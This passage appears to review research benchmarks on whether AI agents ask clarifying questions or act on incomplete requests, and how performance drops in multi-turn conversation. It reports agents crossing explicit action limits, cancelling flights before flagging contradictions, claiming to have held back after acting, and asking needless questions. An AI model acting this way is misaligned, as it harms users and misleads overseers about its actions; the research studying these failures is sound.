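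These rates of serious error are high, but the agents worked without human approval, in simplified environments, on requests that the researchers made vague on purpose. Ji and colleagues present the results as a stress test, not a prediction of how often incidents will happen. Two of the three models were also small versions that newer models have since surpassed.

### What happens when someone answers

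In UnderSpecBench, nobody answers the agents' questions. *Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated user who can. It takes tasks that at least two of three moderately capable models could complete from full instructions and introduces one of four faults: an unclear goal, a false assumption, a missing or wrong detail, or ambiguous wording. False assumptions go beyond underspecification because the user has said something untrue. The simulated user knows the original goal and has one of five personalities, including a hurried one and one that avoids giving details. Such users may not behave like real people, which is a separate problem.

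Without the chance to ask, seven models lost on average 41% to 50% of their success rate on operating-system and database tasks, depending on the fault. They lost 13% to 34% on tasks that used online services through an API, a programming interface. Being able to ask helped with operating systems and databases. When a detail was missing or wrong, it raised success by between 11.5 and 22.6 percentage points for six of the models. (The paper gives two conflicting baselines for the seventh, GPT-5.2.)

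On the API tasks, agents did worse when they could ask questions, by about 25 points when the wording was ambiguous. Bao and colleagues found that agents in conversation sometimes broke the strict format that tool calls require. Others mistook a technical error for a problem with the request and gave up. These findings are some of the best evidence for letting the user answer, because a test that ended when the agent asked its question would have missed both faults.

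Bao and colleagues also measured safety, counting a run as safe if the agent never used a high-risk tool or asked a useful question before first using one. Agents were safe in nearly 60% of risky tasks with an unclear goal, but in only about 29% of those with a false assumption or a missing or wrong detail. The measure is too strict, however, because an agent that finds the missing value in the database and makes the correct change without asking counts as unsafe.

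### Details the agent can find for itself

That flaw in the measure reflects the strongest of the three objections to conversational tests, that agents can often find the missing detail themselves. A single-turn test can check whether they do, as with the wedding in the traveller's calendar. The log studies count every detail missing from users' messages, even those the agent could have found in the files, so they overstate how many requests need a question.

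But a search can't find a decision that the user hasn't written down or hasn't yet made. Context can also mislead an agent. When the target was vague in UnderSpecBench, agents did use the context, and they often acted on a plausible but wrong object. A good test therefore needs some gaps that the agent can fill by searching and others that only the user can fill.

### How much damage agents do in practice

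Serious damage is rare in the logs. Tang, Chen and colleagues judged that 90.5% of their episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes, about one per 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those, the agent crossed an explicit limit on its actions, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation, so a clearer request might not have helped. Anthropic likewise estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its API were irreversible.

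These figures make it hard to argue that harmful guesses are common, at least in coding. But they come from settings where people were often watching. Of the fixes visible in the logs, 91.5% followed an objection from the developer. Tang, Chen and colleagues doubt that developers will keep catching problems this way as agents work longer without supervision. The logs also miss any damage that the developer didn't mention in the chat. The argument from harm is stronger when it rests on severity, since one deleted production database can outweigh thousands of small corrections, and developers would rather find that failure in a test.

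This argument also supports testing with incomplete requests more than it supports testing with conversation. UnderSpecBench detects wrong guesses even though its user speaks only once. The user must be able to answer if the test is to check whether the agent's question drew out the missing fact and whether the agent then used it to do the right task.

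## The case for testing the choice between acting and asking

A test made up entirely of incomplete requests is flawed because an agent that asks about everything will do well on it. The agent will usefully ask which Portland a traveller means, but it will also ask when the traveller has written "Portland, Maine". Some researchers therefore want agents to face the same task in a complete and an incomplete form, and to lose marks for needless questions on the first and harmful guesses on the second.

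On this view, a good agent chooses well between acting and asking. To score that choice, a test designer needs to know which option was better, which depends on how much trouble a wrong guess and a question would each cause the user.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the agent's best guess is wrong with probability p, a wrong guess costs the user L, and a question costs c. If the user's answer would settle the matter, guessing costs p × L on average and asking costs c. The agent should then ask when

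p × L > c

An answer may still leave some doubt, so the general rule is to ask when an answer would reduce the expected loss by more than asking adds to it.

Suppose a booking to the wrong Portland takes 20 minutes to fix, and a question takes the traveller 2 minutes to read and answer. If the agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, guessing takes up 6 minutes on average, so asking saves 4. If the chance is only 5%, guessing takes up 1 minute on average, so asking adds a minute. The break-even chance is c/L, the time a question takes divided by the time a wrong guess takes to fix, which is 10% here. An agent that searches the calendar first may bring p, its chance of guessing wrong, below 10% and no longer need to ask.

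L, the loss from a wrong action, depends mainly on whether the user can undo it. If the ticket is non-refundable and a wrong one sets the traveller back the equivalent of 600 minutes, asking saves 28 minutes on average even at a 5% chance of error. The chance of error at which asking and acting do equally well falls to one in 300.

The value of c rises when the user is away. If the traveller is asleep and the delay is as bad as losing another 30 minutes, perhaps because the fare may rise, c is 32 minutes. At a 30% chance of error, guessing loses an average of 6 minutes if the ticket is refundable and 180 if it isn't, so the agent should now guess in the first case and wait for an answer in the second. It can also reduce the loss from waiting by doing everything that doesn't depend on the answer.

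The agent can also act and state its assumption. Suppose it books a refundable ticket to Oregon and says so at the top of its reply. If it has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the traveller would notice an error straight away and need 5 minutes to correct it, the average time lost is 1.5 minutes, which is less than a question would take. If the ticket is non-refundable, the statement comes too late to help.

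### Measures of asking

Researchers use several measures to judge these choices:

- **Asking rate:** the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asks a question.
- **False-alarm rate:** the share of complete tasks on which it asks one.
- **Question relevance:** the share of its questions that concern something missing. Some tests instead report coverage, the share of missing details that the questions reach.
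- **Number of questions:** the average per task, which some tests replace with the number of turns.
- **Regret:** how much worse the agent did than a reference strategy, at the costs the test sets.

Suppose an agent is given 50 bookings, each in a complete and an incomplete form, for 100 tasks in all. A guess is wrong 30% of the time on incomplete tasks and never on complete ones. A wrong guess wastes 20 minutes, and a question takes 2. The best strategy is to ask on every incomplete task and on no complete one, which takes 100 minutes in total. The third agent below tries to choose when to ask but sometimes gets it wrong.

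| | Always asks | Never asks | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking rate | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Minutes lost | 200 | 300 | 150 |
| Regret in minutes | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Success rate if a user answers | 100% | 85% | 97% |
| Success rate if nobody answers | 0% | 85% | 52% |

The agent that chooses between acting and asking wastes the least time, but it doesn't have the highest success rate in either of the last two rows. If a test has a user who answers and counts only successes, it doesn't penalize questions, so the agent that always asks scores highest. If nobody answers and an unanswered question ends the run, asking leads to failure and the agent that never asks scores highest. A designer who wants to reward good choices has to set realistic penalties both for asking unnecessarily and for acting when the agent should have asked.

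### How real tests set the prices

AskBench shows how much a penalty for asking can matter. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces the benchmark, which draws its questions from existing tests of mathematics, medicine, science and reasoning. In one half, AskMind, a language model removed or blurred details in 400 questions and listed what was missing. (The other half adds false claims.) A second model plays the user, revealing only what the assistant asks about, and also grades the answer. The assistant normally has three turns and must answer by the last.

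Under these rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of the AskMind questions correctly. Its score fell to 5.5% on a stricter version that allows two turns and requires the first to contain only questions, so a correct answer given immediately no longer earns credit. Zhao and colleagues present this version as a stress test and explain that general-purpose models often break the rule by answering immediately. The test measures whether a model will hold back an answer, but holding back is useful only when the model needs to ask a question first.

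They also trained a small model to ask, using explicit rewards. During the information-gathering turns, the model lost 2 points for giving an answer and 0.8 for a question that covered none of the listed missing details. It gained 0.8 for a question that covered at least one and 1 for a question that covered them all. The model was therefore rewarded simply for asking a relevant question, whereas the Portland calculation always counts asking as a burden on the user.

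The training raised accuracy on AskMind from 33.2% to 61.5%, but it had a side effect on IN3, a set of both vague and clear tasks. The trained model asked questions on 94.1% of the vague tasks, up from 64.7%, but answered only 62.5% of the clear tasks directly, down from 100%. These percentages fit a sample of only about 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones, so the size of the change is very uncertain. Zhao and colleagues treat direct answers as a secondary measure and suggest that developers can adjust the bias towards asking according to how burdensome interaction is.

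### Balanced test sets

Anthropic advises test writers to guard against this kind of one-sided result. For example, to test web search in its chat assistant, the company wrote some questions that call for a search, such as one about the weather, and others that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the model's instructions and the test. The same approach could easily be used for clarifying questions. Half of the requests would leave out needed details, such as "Portland, next Friday", and the other half would give a full itinerary.

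An equal split between complete and incomplete requests is good for measuring the asking and false-alarm rates, but adding up the lost time across such a set can mislead. Suppose only 10 of the 100 bookings were incomplete. The agent that never asks would lose 60 minutes, the one that chooses when to ask would lose 46, and the one that always asks would still lose 200. Constant asking is now much worse than never asking, although none of the agents has changed. A developer should measure the two rates on a balanced set and then weight them by how often real users leave something out.

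### Telling the two forms apart

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the paired design to agents that use tools. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, including travel booking, shopping and file management. The agent should act in one version of each task, while a single change to the request, the data or the tools creates a second version in which it should ask for clarification or refuse. For tasks that change something in the environment, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges its final message.

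An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that acts at random has an expected score of at most 25%. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back.

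Only 69 of the pairs involve a missing detail or an ambiguous action. Most concern other reasons to stop, such as a broken tool or conflicting records. The models averaged about 51% on missing details and 39% on ambiguous actions, so they were worse at detecting that a request was ambiguous than that it was incomplete.

Liu and colleagues also separate how well a model tells the two versions apart from how readily it acts. They borrow a measure from signal-detection theory:

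d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here a hit means the agent holds back when it should, a false alarm means it holds back when it should act, and z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have similar d′ scores, 1.78 and 1.73, but GPT-5.5 acts much more readily. It was right on 87% of the tasks that called for action and 61% of those that called for restraint, while Opus 4.7 was right on 76% and 79%, respectively.

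Under the rule for when to ask, every user benefits from an agent with a higher d′, but how ready the agent should be to act depends on L and c. GPT-5.5's balance may suit someone who wants restaurant suggestions, and Opus 4.7's may suit someone buying non-refundable tickets. Readiness to act is also easier to change than d′. In a different harness, Opus 4.7's accuracy rose to 92% in cases where it should hold back and fell to 70% in cases where it should act.

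The models did not seem to adjust for the stakes. They held back on about 63% of tasks that would change something in the environment and 62% of those that were only requests for information. UnderSpecBench found much the same when it varied the possible damage.

Some agents also held back too late, when asking a question had lost most of its value. One task asked agents to cancel a flight and rebook with contradictory requirements, and seven models cancelled the flight before mentioning the contradiction. Across the benchmark, agents took a critical action and then claimed to have held back in 2.6% of the runs where they should have stopped.

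AgentAbstain is better evidence about whether models hold back from acting than about whether they ask. It scores a clarifying question such as "Oregon or Maine?" the same as a refusal such as "I can't help with that." No user ever replies, so the test can't show whether a question would have led to the right booking. Each model attempted each task only once, and the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so small differences in rank mean little.

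### Asking about the right thing

An agent can correctly decide to ask and still ask a useless question. AskBench measures this through coverage, which it defines more strictly than usual as the share of answered tasks in which the assistant resolved every missing detail before answering. Coverage on AskMind was only 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.8% for GPT-4.1, compared with 67.9% for the small model trained to ask. AskBench also counts a question as redundant if the assistant asks it after every missing detail is settled, which the trained model did in 3% of tasks.

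*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measures how quickly coding assistants get the details they need. It uses three incomplete versions of each of 750 programming problems. One removes the goal, one removes constraints, and one replaces precise terms with vague ones. For example, "return the sum of all even numbers" becomes "write a function to process them". The simulated user is a simple program that looks for keywords in the assistant's question and returns a stored answer.

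The main measures are the share of missing details the assistant recovers and the average turn in which it recovers them. A combined score gives full credit for a detail recovered in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third.

| Model | Details recovered | Average turn | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.90 | 0.61 |
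| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.40 | 0.37 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 38.5% | 1.60 | 0.28 |

The average turn at which a model recovers details means little without the recovery rate, because the average leaves out details the model never recovers. CodeLlama-70B has a lower average than Claude Opus 4.1, but it missed most of the details.

ClarEval also applies its penalty per turn, so it penalises five questions in one message no more than one question. Li and colleagues observe that GPT-5-Coder tends to group its questions, while Qwen2.5-Coder asks about one thing, waits for the answer, and then asks about another. Grouping questions probably saves most users time, although a long list takes effort to answer and some questions may depend on the answers to others.

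The benchmark has no fully specified tasks, and its instructions tell every assistant to ask when something is unclear rather than guess. Its results therefore measure how well assistants ask questions when told to. They don't measure how often assistants ask unnecessary questions, and they give little indication of how often assistants would ask without that instruction.

### Regret over a whole conversation

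RegretBench tries to put successes, questions and wasted effort on one scale. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, published it in July 2026. It uses ambiguous questions such as "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?", which could refer to more than one fort. The simulated user has one reading in mind, and the assistant can ask up to five questions before answering. Each conversation earns a reward:

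reward = U − C − P

U is 1 if the assistant settles on the user's reading and 0 if it doesn't. C rises with the amount of text the assistant writes. P is the sum of several penalties, including those for questions that don't help distinguish the readings and for questions asked after the reading is clear.

Regret is a reference planner's reward minus the assistant's. Ta and colleagues normalise it by dividing it by the planner's gain over answering immediately. A normalised regret of 0 means the assistant did as well as the planner, and 1 means it did no better than the best immediate answer. The planner works from the list of possible readings, which the assistant never sees, so some regret is probably unavoidable.

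| Model | Correct reading | Clarifying turns | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the correct reading equally often, so a test that counted only successes would score them the same. But Scout used nearly twice as many clarifying turns, and the extra turns offset almost all of its gain from asking. K2-V2, which almost never asked, found the correct reading in only 39% of conversations.

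K2-Think V2's very low score owes more to how the benchmark weighs text than to how often the model asked for clarification. The model took about twice as many clarifying turns as Scout, but its text added about 20 times as much to C. Because C counts the assistant's words and not the user's effort, a short question that sends the traveller off to find a passport number adds less to C than a long question that is easy to answer.

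Asking didn't always help. In a separate set of product searches, where the assistant had to identify the item a shopper wanted, the best of three models had a normalised regret of 0.99 and the worst had 2.01, so on average their questions brought almost no benefit or did harm. The benefit of asking also depends on the user's replies. When the simulated user became vague, Qwen 3.5 Flash nearly doubled its clarifying turns, from 1.07 to 1.98, but found the correct interpretation slightly less often.

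RegretBench comes closest of these benchmarks to the rule for when to ask, but it penalises every wrong answer equally. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that high-stakes uses may justify extra confirmation. The benchmark also has no complete versions of its questions, so it can penalise an assistant for asking for too long but not for asking when the question was already clear.

### Who decides that a question was necessary

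In most of these tests, a person or a language model deletes a detail from a complete request and labels the shortened request incomplete. But the detail may not affect the result, or the agent may be able to infer it or look it up. In those cases, an agent loses marks for sensibly going ahead and gains them for asking a pointless question.

On AskBench's AskMind questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% correctly but resolved every missing detail in only 12.4%. It therefore answered at least 44% correctly with one or more of the listed details unresolved. Some of these answers must have been lucky, since many of the questions are multiple-choice, and the model may have remembered others from the original tests. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many of the listed details were unnecessary.

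One example in the paper asks for a diagnosis from a heart tracing (an ECG). The shortened question omits the ECG findings, the patient's age and medical history, and the sudden onset of the pain. The assistant clearly needs the findings. If they point plainly to a heart attack, it may not need the patient's age, but the list makes every item a requirement.

Zhao and colleagues audited 50 AskMind tasks and judged the lists complete in 45. The audit looked for important details missing from the lists, so a list could pass while including unnecessary details. The researchers acknowledge that some of the removed information wasn't strictly decisive.

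ClarEval has a similar problem with "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'", a vague version of a request to sort a list by that field. Li and colleagues credit GPT-5-Coder for asking whether the order should be ascending or descending, and mark CodeLlama-70B as a failure for choosing ascending. But the original request, as printed in the paper, doesn't give an order either. Ascending order is the usual default and takes seconds to reverse, so p × L is tiny and most programmers would probably prefer the agent to sort the list without asking.

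Three senior engineers checked whether each ClarEval task was impossible to solve without assumptions. That standard is too loose, because almost every request requires some assumptions. In a separate check, experts rated 50 of the vague requests about as natural as real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. This is evidence that the wording is realistic, but not that the assistant needed to ask a question.

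Other benchmarks use stricter checks. In AgentAbstain, deleting a detail counts only if it leaves the request without a value that the critical action needs. A second language model then looks for reasons the agent could still have gone ahead. Three people reviewed 100 of the finished pairs, and each judged at least 94 well designed.

RegretBench starts with questions that other researchers had already found ambiguous and removes those where asking would be odd. It drops "What is Neymar known for?" because nearly everyone means the footballer, but keeps "What did Bernoulli discover?" because several famous scientists had that name. It also drops questions whose answer is the same under every interpretation. In effect, this keeps questions where p is fairly high and a wrong guess matters. The filter removed about a third of the questions from the largest source.

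Even a careful yes-or-no label doesn't reflect how much a mistake would matter. A 5% chance of choosing the wrong Portland easily justifies a question if the ticket is non-refundable, but not if it is refundable. The ClariQ challenge comes closer to what the rule requires by rating each request's need for clarification on a scale from 1 to 4. Designers could go further and estimate p by running several agents on the shortened request without letting them ask, then counting how often the result is wrong. They would still have to state their assumptions about L and c.

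The drawbacks of asking and of acting without asking differ between organisations and, as the survey of developers who use coding agents suggests, between users. Liu and colleagues describe their labels as conventions about what a reasonable agent should do without further instructions. An employer's approval rules or a user's stated preferences could reverse some of them. For example, a traveller who has told the agent never to book without checking wants to be asked even when the agent is almost certain of the answer.

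## Whether scores on complete requests predict performance in conversation

Most published scores come from complete requests. Someone choosing an assistant needs to know whether those scores predict performance when users give the same details over several messages. A fair comparison uses the same task in both forms, with the same facts and grader, because two different benchmarks may differ in difficulty.

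Laban and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in May 2025, and several later ones reuse or adapt its method.

### Splitting a request into pieces

One task is a school mathematics problem about how long Jay needs to accumulate 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He loses 8 an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

In the complete version, the assistant gets all of this in one message. For the conversation, Laban and colleagues split the problem into five pieces: when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that snowballs melt. If the pieces arrive in that order, an assistant that answers after the fourth will probably say three hours, then have to abandon that answer when the user mentions the melting.

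A language model proposed the pieces for each task, and the researchers checked and edited them. On tasks with a right answer, a conversation goes as follows:

1. The simulated user, played by the small model GPT-4o-mini, sends the first piece, which always states the overall goal.
2. The assistant replies however it likes. Nobody has told it that the request is incomplete.
3. A language model decides whether the reply contains a full attempt at an answer. If it does, the software extracts the answer and the original benchmark's grader scores it.
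4. If the answer is wrong, or the assistant didn't give one, the user picks the remaining piece that fits the conversation best and puts it in its own words. It reveals at most one piece per turn.
5. The conversation ends when the assistant gets the answer right or the user runs out of pieces.

These rules help the assistant in one way. It can answer after every message and needs to be correct only once, whereas it gets only one try at a complete request.

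Splitting a request could also lower scores by losing a fact or making the wording awkward. As a control, Laban and colleagues gave the assistant all the pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list. Models kept 95.1% of their complete-request score on average, so lost facts and awkward wording explain little of the drop in conversation. Three of the weaker models kept only 86% to 92%. The researchers also read a sample of the conversations and judged that mistakes by the simulated user or the scoring software had hurt the assistant in fewer than 2% of them.

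### How much scores fell

The experiment covered 15 models, 600 instructions and six kinds of task. With ten runs per instruction, it produced more than 200,000 conversations. Two of the tasks, describing a table and summarising documents, have graded scores. The other four have right or wrong answers, and the published results give these averages across the 15 models:

| Task | Complete request | Conversation |
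|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | 72% | 51% |
| Querying a database | 88% | 36% |
| Calling software tools | 90% | 51% |
| School mathematics | 87% | 60% |

Laban and colleagues summarise the overall fall in three ways that seem to disagree:

- The 39% in their abstract is a relative loss. For each model and task, they divided the score in conversation by the score on complete requests, and on average 61% was left.
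- The 35% in their opening figure matches the fall in percentage points on the four right-or-wrong tasks, from 84% to 49%.
- The 25 points in their introduction is a fall from about 90% to 65%. They don't say which results they averaged to get it, and the main results table shows a larger fall.

Newer models have replaced all 15, so these scores don't describe current models. Two smaller experiments in the same paper help explain when the loss occurs. In the first, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became less reliable even when the researchers split a request into only two pieces, and splitting it further made little difference. In the second, the user supplied a German document for translation two sentences at a time, and neither model performed worse. A new sentence doesn't change the earlier translations, whereas the detail that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

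### Aptitude and unreliability

An average of 60% could mean that a model always solves six problems in ten, or that it solves nearly every problem about six times in ten. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and defined two measures from the spread of its scores:

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Both are then averages over all instructions. The paper illustrates them with ten imaginary instructions whose average score falls from 90 to 60:

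| | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete requests: nine always succeed, one always fails | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Conversation, if six always succeed and four always fail | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Conversation, if nine succeed in six or seven runs of ten and one always fails | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The real results were more like the last row. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, and unreliability more than doubled. Scores from good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

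The models could therefore still reach most of the answers, but much less consistently. A small loss of aptitude can still mean many more wrong answers for users. On a right-or-wrong task, if a model's successes on an instruction fall from ten in ten runs to six, its aptitude stays at 100, but a user who has the conversation once has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, did not make the models reliable. With the assistant and the simulated user both at zero, unreliability for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed at around 30 points or more. Laban and colleagues explain that one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

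### Whether newer models still lose

Newer models do somewhat better, but their scores still drop in conversation. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same six tasks in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 13.7 points lower in conversation than on complete requests, Grok 4.5 scored 16.4 lower and the much older GPT-4o 19.3 lower. In the original results GPT-4o lost about 28 points across the six tasks, so differences in set-up affect the size of the drop, and it's safer to compare models within one study than across the two.

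Models also do worse in other kinds of conversation. *TurnWise* (2026) compares each model's replies in multi-turn chat with its own single-turn performance, and even GPT-5 Chat did worse in the longer chats. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses threads of questions from real patients, GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-ups. But the follow-ups are different questions and may be harder, so the conversation may explain only part of the drop.

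### Requests that change along the way

The snowball user only adds facts, but real users also correct themselves and change what they are asking for. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026) presents a test that includes all three behaviors.

Their method works backwards from an existing benchmark task. In one database task, the user ultimately wants the number of female customers born before 1950 in the district of Sokolov. The researchers invent earlier turns in which the user leaves out a condition, gives a wrong value and later corrects it, or asks for something related, such as a list of the customers instead of a count. Every conversation ends with the user wanting the same result as in the original task, so the benchmark's own grader can score the final answer.

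In the main experiment, each kind of change happens twice, which makes up to seven user messages. The user's lines come mostly from a script. Results for five of the nine models, with the complete request first and the changing conversation second, were:

| Model | Mathematics | Database | Web-style search | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
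| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

The mathematics column is the most reliable because it uses 200 problems per model. The SWE-bench column uses only 50 tasks, so GPT-5.5's drop from 86% to 80% is a difference of three tasks and could easily be due to chance.

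GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero there. An agent could make at most 100 tool calls after each user message, and Tack and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 and several other agents reached this limit. These agents used most of their calls to search and read files, and fewer than 4 in 100 to run or edit code. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 were allowed 200 calls because they reached the limit more readily. A zero here therefore means that an agent ran out of calls under a particular limit. It doesn't show that the agent misunderstood the user, and it isn't comparable with DeepSeek's unchanged 76%.

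Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately. On mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 96% when the user only added details, 97% when the user only corrected them, and 87.5% when the user switched tasks. Switching tasks was therefore the main difficulty. On search, GPT-5.5's score fell 19 points when the user only added details, more than the 8 points it fell when the user made all three kinds of change. With 100 tasks, some of this unexpected difference may be due to chance.

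The design of the test, rather than progress since 2025, may explain much of why models lost so little when users added details. GPT-5.1 lost only one point on mathematics when the user added details over three messages. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.2 on problems from the same source, using the pieces from the 2025 test, and its score fell from 94.5% to 69.6%. Those conversations split the problems into smaller pieces, and the models' settings may also have differed. A developer therefore can't predict performance in conversation by subtracting a fixed amount from a published score.

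### What complete requests do predict

Scores on complete requests could still be useful if they ranked assistants in the same order as scores in conversation. In the 2025 results, the two rankings were roughly similar. When each model's scores are averaged over the four right-or-wrong tasks, the rank correlation between complete requests and conversation is about 0.82 across all 15 models. The same models scored lowest in both settings.

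Scores on complete requests predict the ranking in conversation much less reliably among the top models. For the 11 models that scored above 85% on complete requests, the correlation between the two scores drops to about 0.54. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 96% on complete requests and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87%, but in conversation they scored 54% and 55%. GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower than DeepSeek-R1 on complete requests but nearly 9 points higher in conversation.

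Results from Tack and colleagues suggest that scores on complete requests predict performance in conversation better when they differ more between models. On search, where these scores ranged from 17% to 65%, the nine models ranked in almost the same order after the request had changed six times. On mathematics, every model started between 95.5% and 99%, so there were almost no differences that could persist through the conversation.

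Some researchers conclude that performance on complete requests doesn't predict robustness in conversation. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models that search a collection of documents before they answer. They split 750 questions into clues and ran 1.5 million conversations. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used everything the user had written so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message.

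HippoRAG2, the best search method on complete questions, lost more points in conversation than any other method, but its lead was large enough that it still had the highest score. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points and also stayed first among the models. Llama 3.3 70B led Gemma 4 31B by 5.1 points on complete questions, but that lead disappeared in conversation.

Scores on complete requests are a poor predictor of robustness, meaning how little a system's score drops in conversation. They are better at predicting the final score in conversation, which usually matters more to a buyer. A system that leads by 20 points on complete requests will probably still lead in conversation, but a 3-point lead is weak evidence of which system will do better there.

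### Premature answers

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to assistants answering too soon. They sorted the programming and mathematics conversations by when the assistant first tried a full answer. The average score was 30.9 when that attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. An assistant that answers early has to guess the missing details, and they argue that it then builds on those guesses when it should discard them. The programs the assistants wrote support this, since even the correct ones were 27% longer in conversation than for complete requests.

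The comparison can't prove that answering early causes the failure, because assistants may answer early on the problems they are most likely to misread. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, offer a better test by training small open models in two stages on mathematics problems split in the same way. The first stage mostly taught a model to wait, or to ask for a missing detail, until it had all the information. The second taught it to answer at the end of a conversation as it would have answered a single message containing the same information.

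Llama 3.1 8B originally scored 44.7% in conversation and 71.5% on the single-message list. Its conversation score rose to 55.6% after the first stage and 71.7% after both. The first stage, which taught the model to wait, closed about two-fifths of the gap, but some of that gain may have come from the examples of correct final answers that stage also included.

Across five models, the full method closed between 75% and 100% of the gap in mathematics, so the models could evidently already solve the problems. Instructing them to wait, without training, helped little and sometimes made performance worse.

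### Mistaken intentions

Liu and colleagues argue that a model trained to be helpful has good reason to give a provisional answer early, and that the problem arises after the user's next message. If the user adds a fact without objecting to the answer, the model may wrongly treat this as approval. On this account, the model can do the task but misinterprets what the user wants.

One remedy that has been tested is a mediator, a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant. The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with successful complete requests.

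With GPT-5.2, the mediator raised the average over the four right-or-wrong tasks from 48.5% to 72.6%. The scores on complete requests average 91.1% (the paper reports 92.7%), so the mediator recovered a little over half the loss. With GPT-4o-mini, the mediator worked much better than a plain summary of the conversation or a tool that stored facts about the user.

The theory behind the remedy is less convincing. Liu and colleagues claim that larger models and better training can't close the gap on their own, because the user has left out information that the model needs. Users do this in many real conversations, but in this test the user has supplied every piece by the end; otherwise the mediator couldn't write a complete request. Liu and colleagues also cite a constant loss of about 60% across models, but that figure is the share of the score that models kept. The training results from Chen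 and colleagues are direct evidence against the claim, at least for small models and mathematics.

The account fits task switching better. After each message in the mathematics conversations, Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after the user had added details twice, but only 82% of the time after two switches. Most of the lost accuracy also came from switches.

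### The assistant's own earlier replies

The mediator restates the user's request and hides the assistant's earlier replies, which may contain wrong answers. One of its example rules is to take details only from the user and ignore what the AI wrote. The gain could come from either restating the request or hiding the earlier replies.

Li and colleagues tested how much the assistant's earlier replies contributed to the loss in performance. They took finished conversations, kept every user message, and replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". The same model then wrote a new final answer. If its earlier replies were the main cause of the loss, replacing them should have removed most of it.

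It raised the average score by only 2.7 points, from 55.0 to 57.7, which is about a seventh of the average gap between complete requests and conversation. GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-14B all improved, but DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points. Results varied just as widely by task, with a gain of 22.3 points in tool calling and a loss of 13.3 in programming. An earlier reply can contain a half-finished program worth keeping as well as a bad guess.

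The small average gain is the net result of many changes in both directions. On the right-or-wrong tasks, the neutral replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Shorter conversations don't explain the gain. When Li and colleagues repeated the neutral word until each reply was as long as the original, the gain on a smaller set of conversations was almost the same, 6.8 points compared with 6.9.

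The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than on the complete request. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement raised the score, although most individual replacements made no difference. Some of the improvements are probably due to chance, because each conversation had about six replies to replace. When they ran 60 of the most influential replacements three times, only 43 had the same kind of effect each time.

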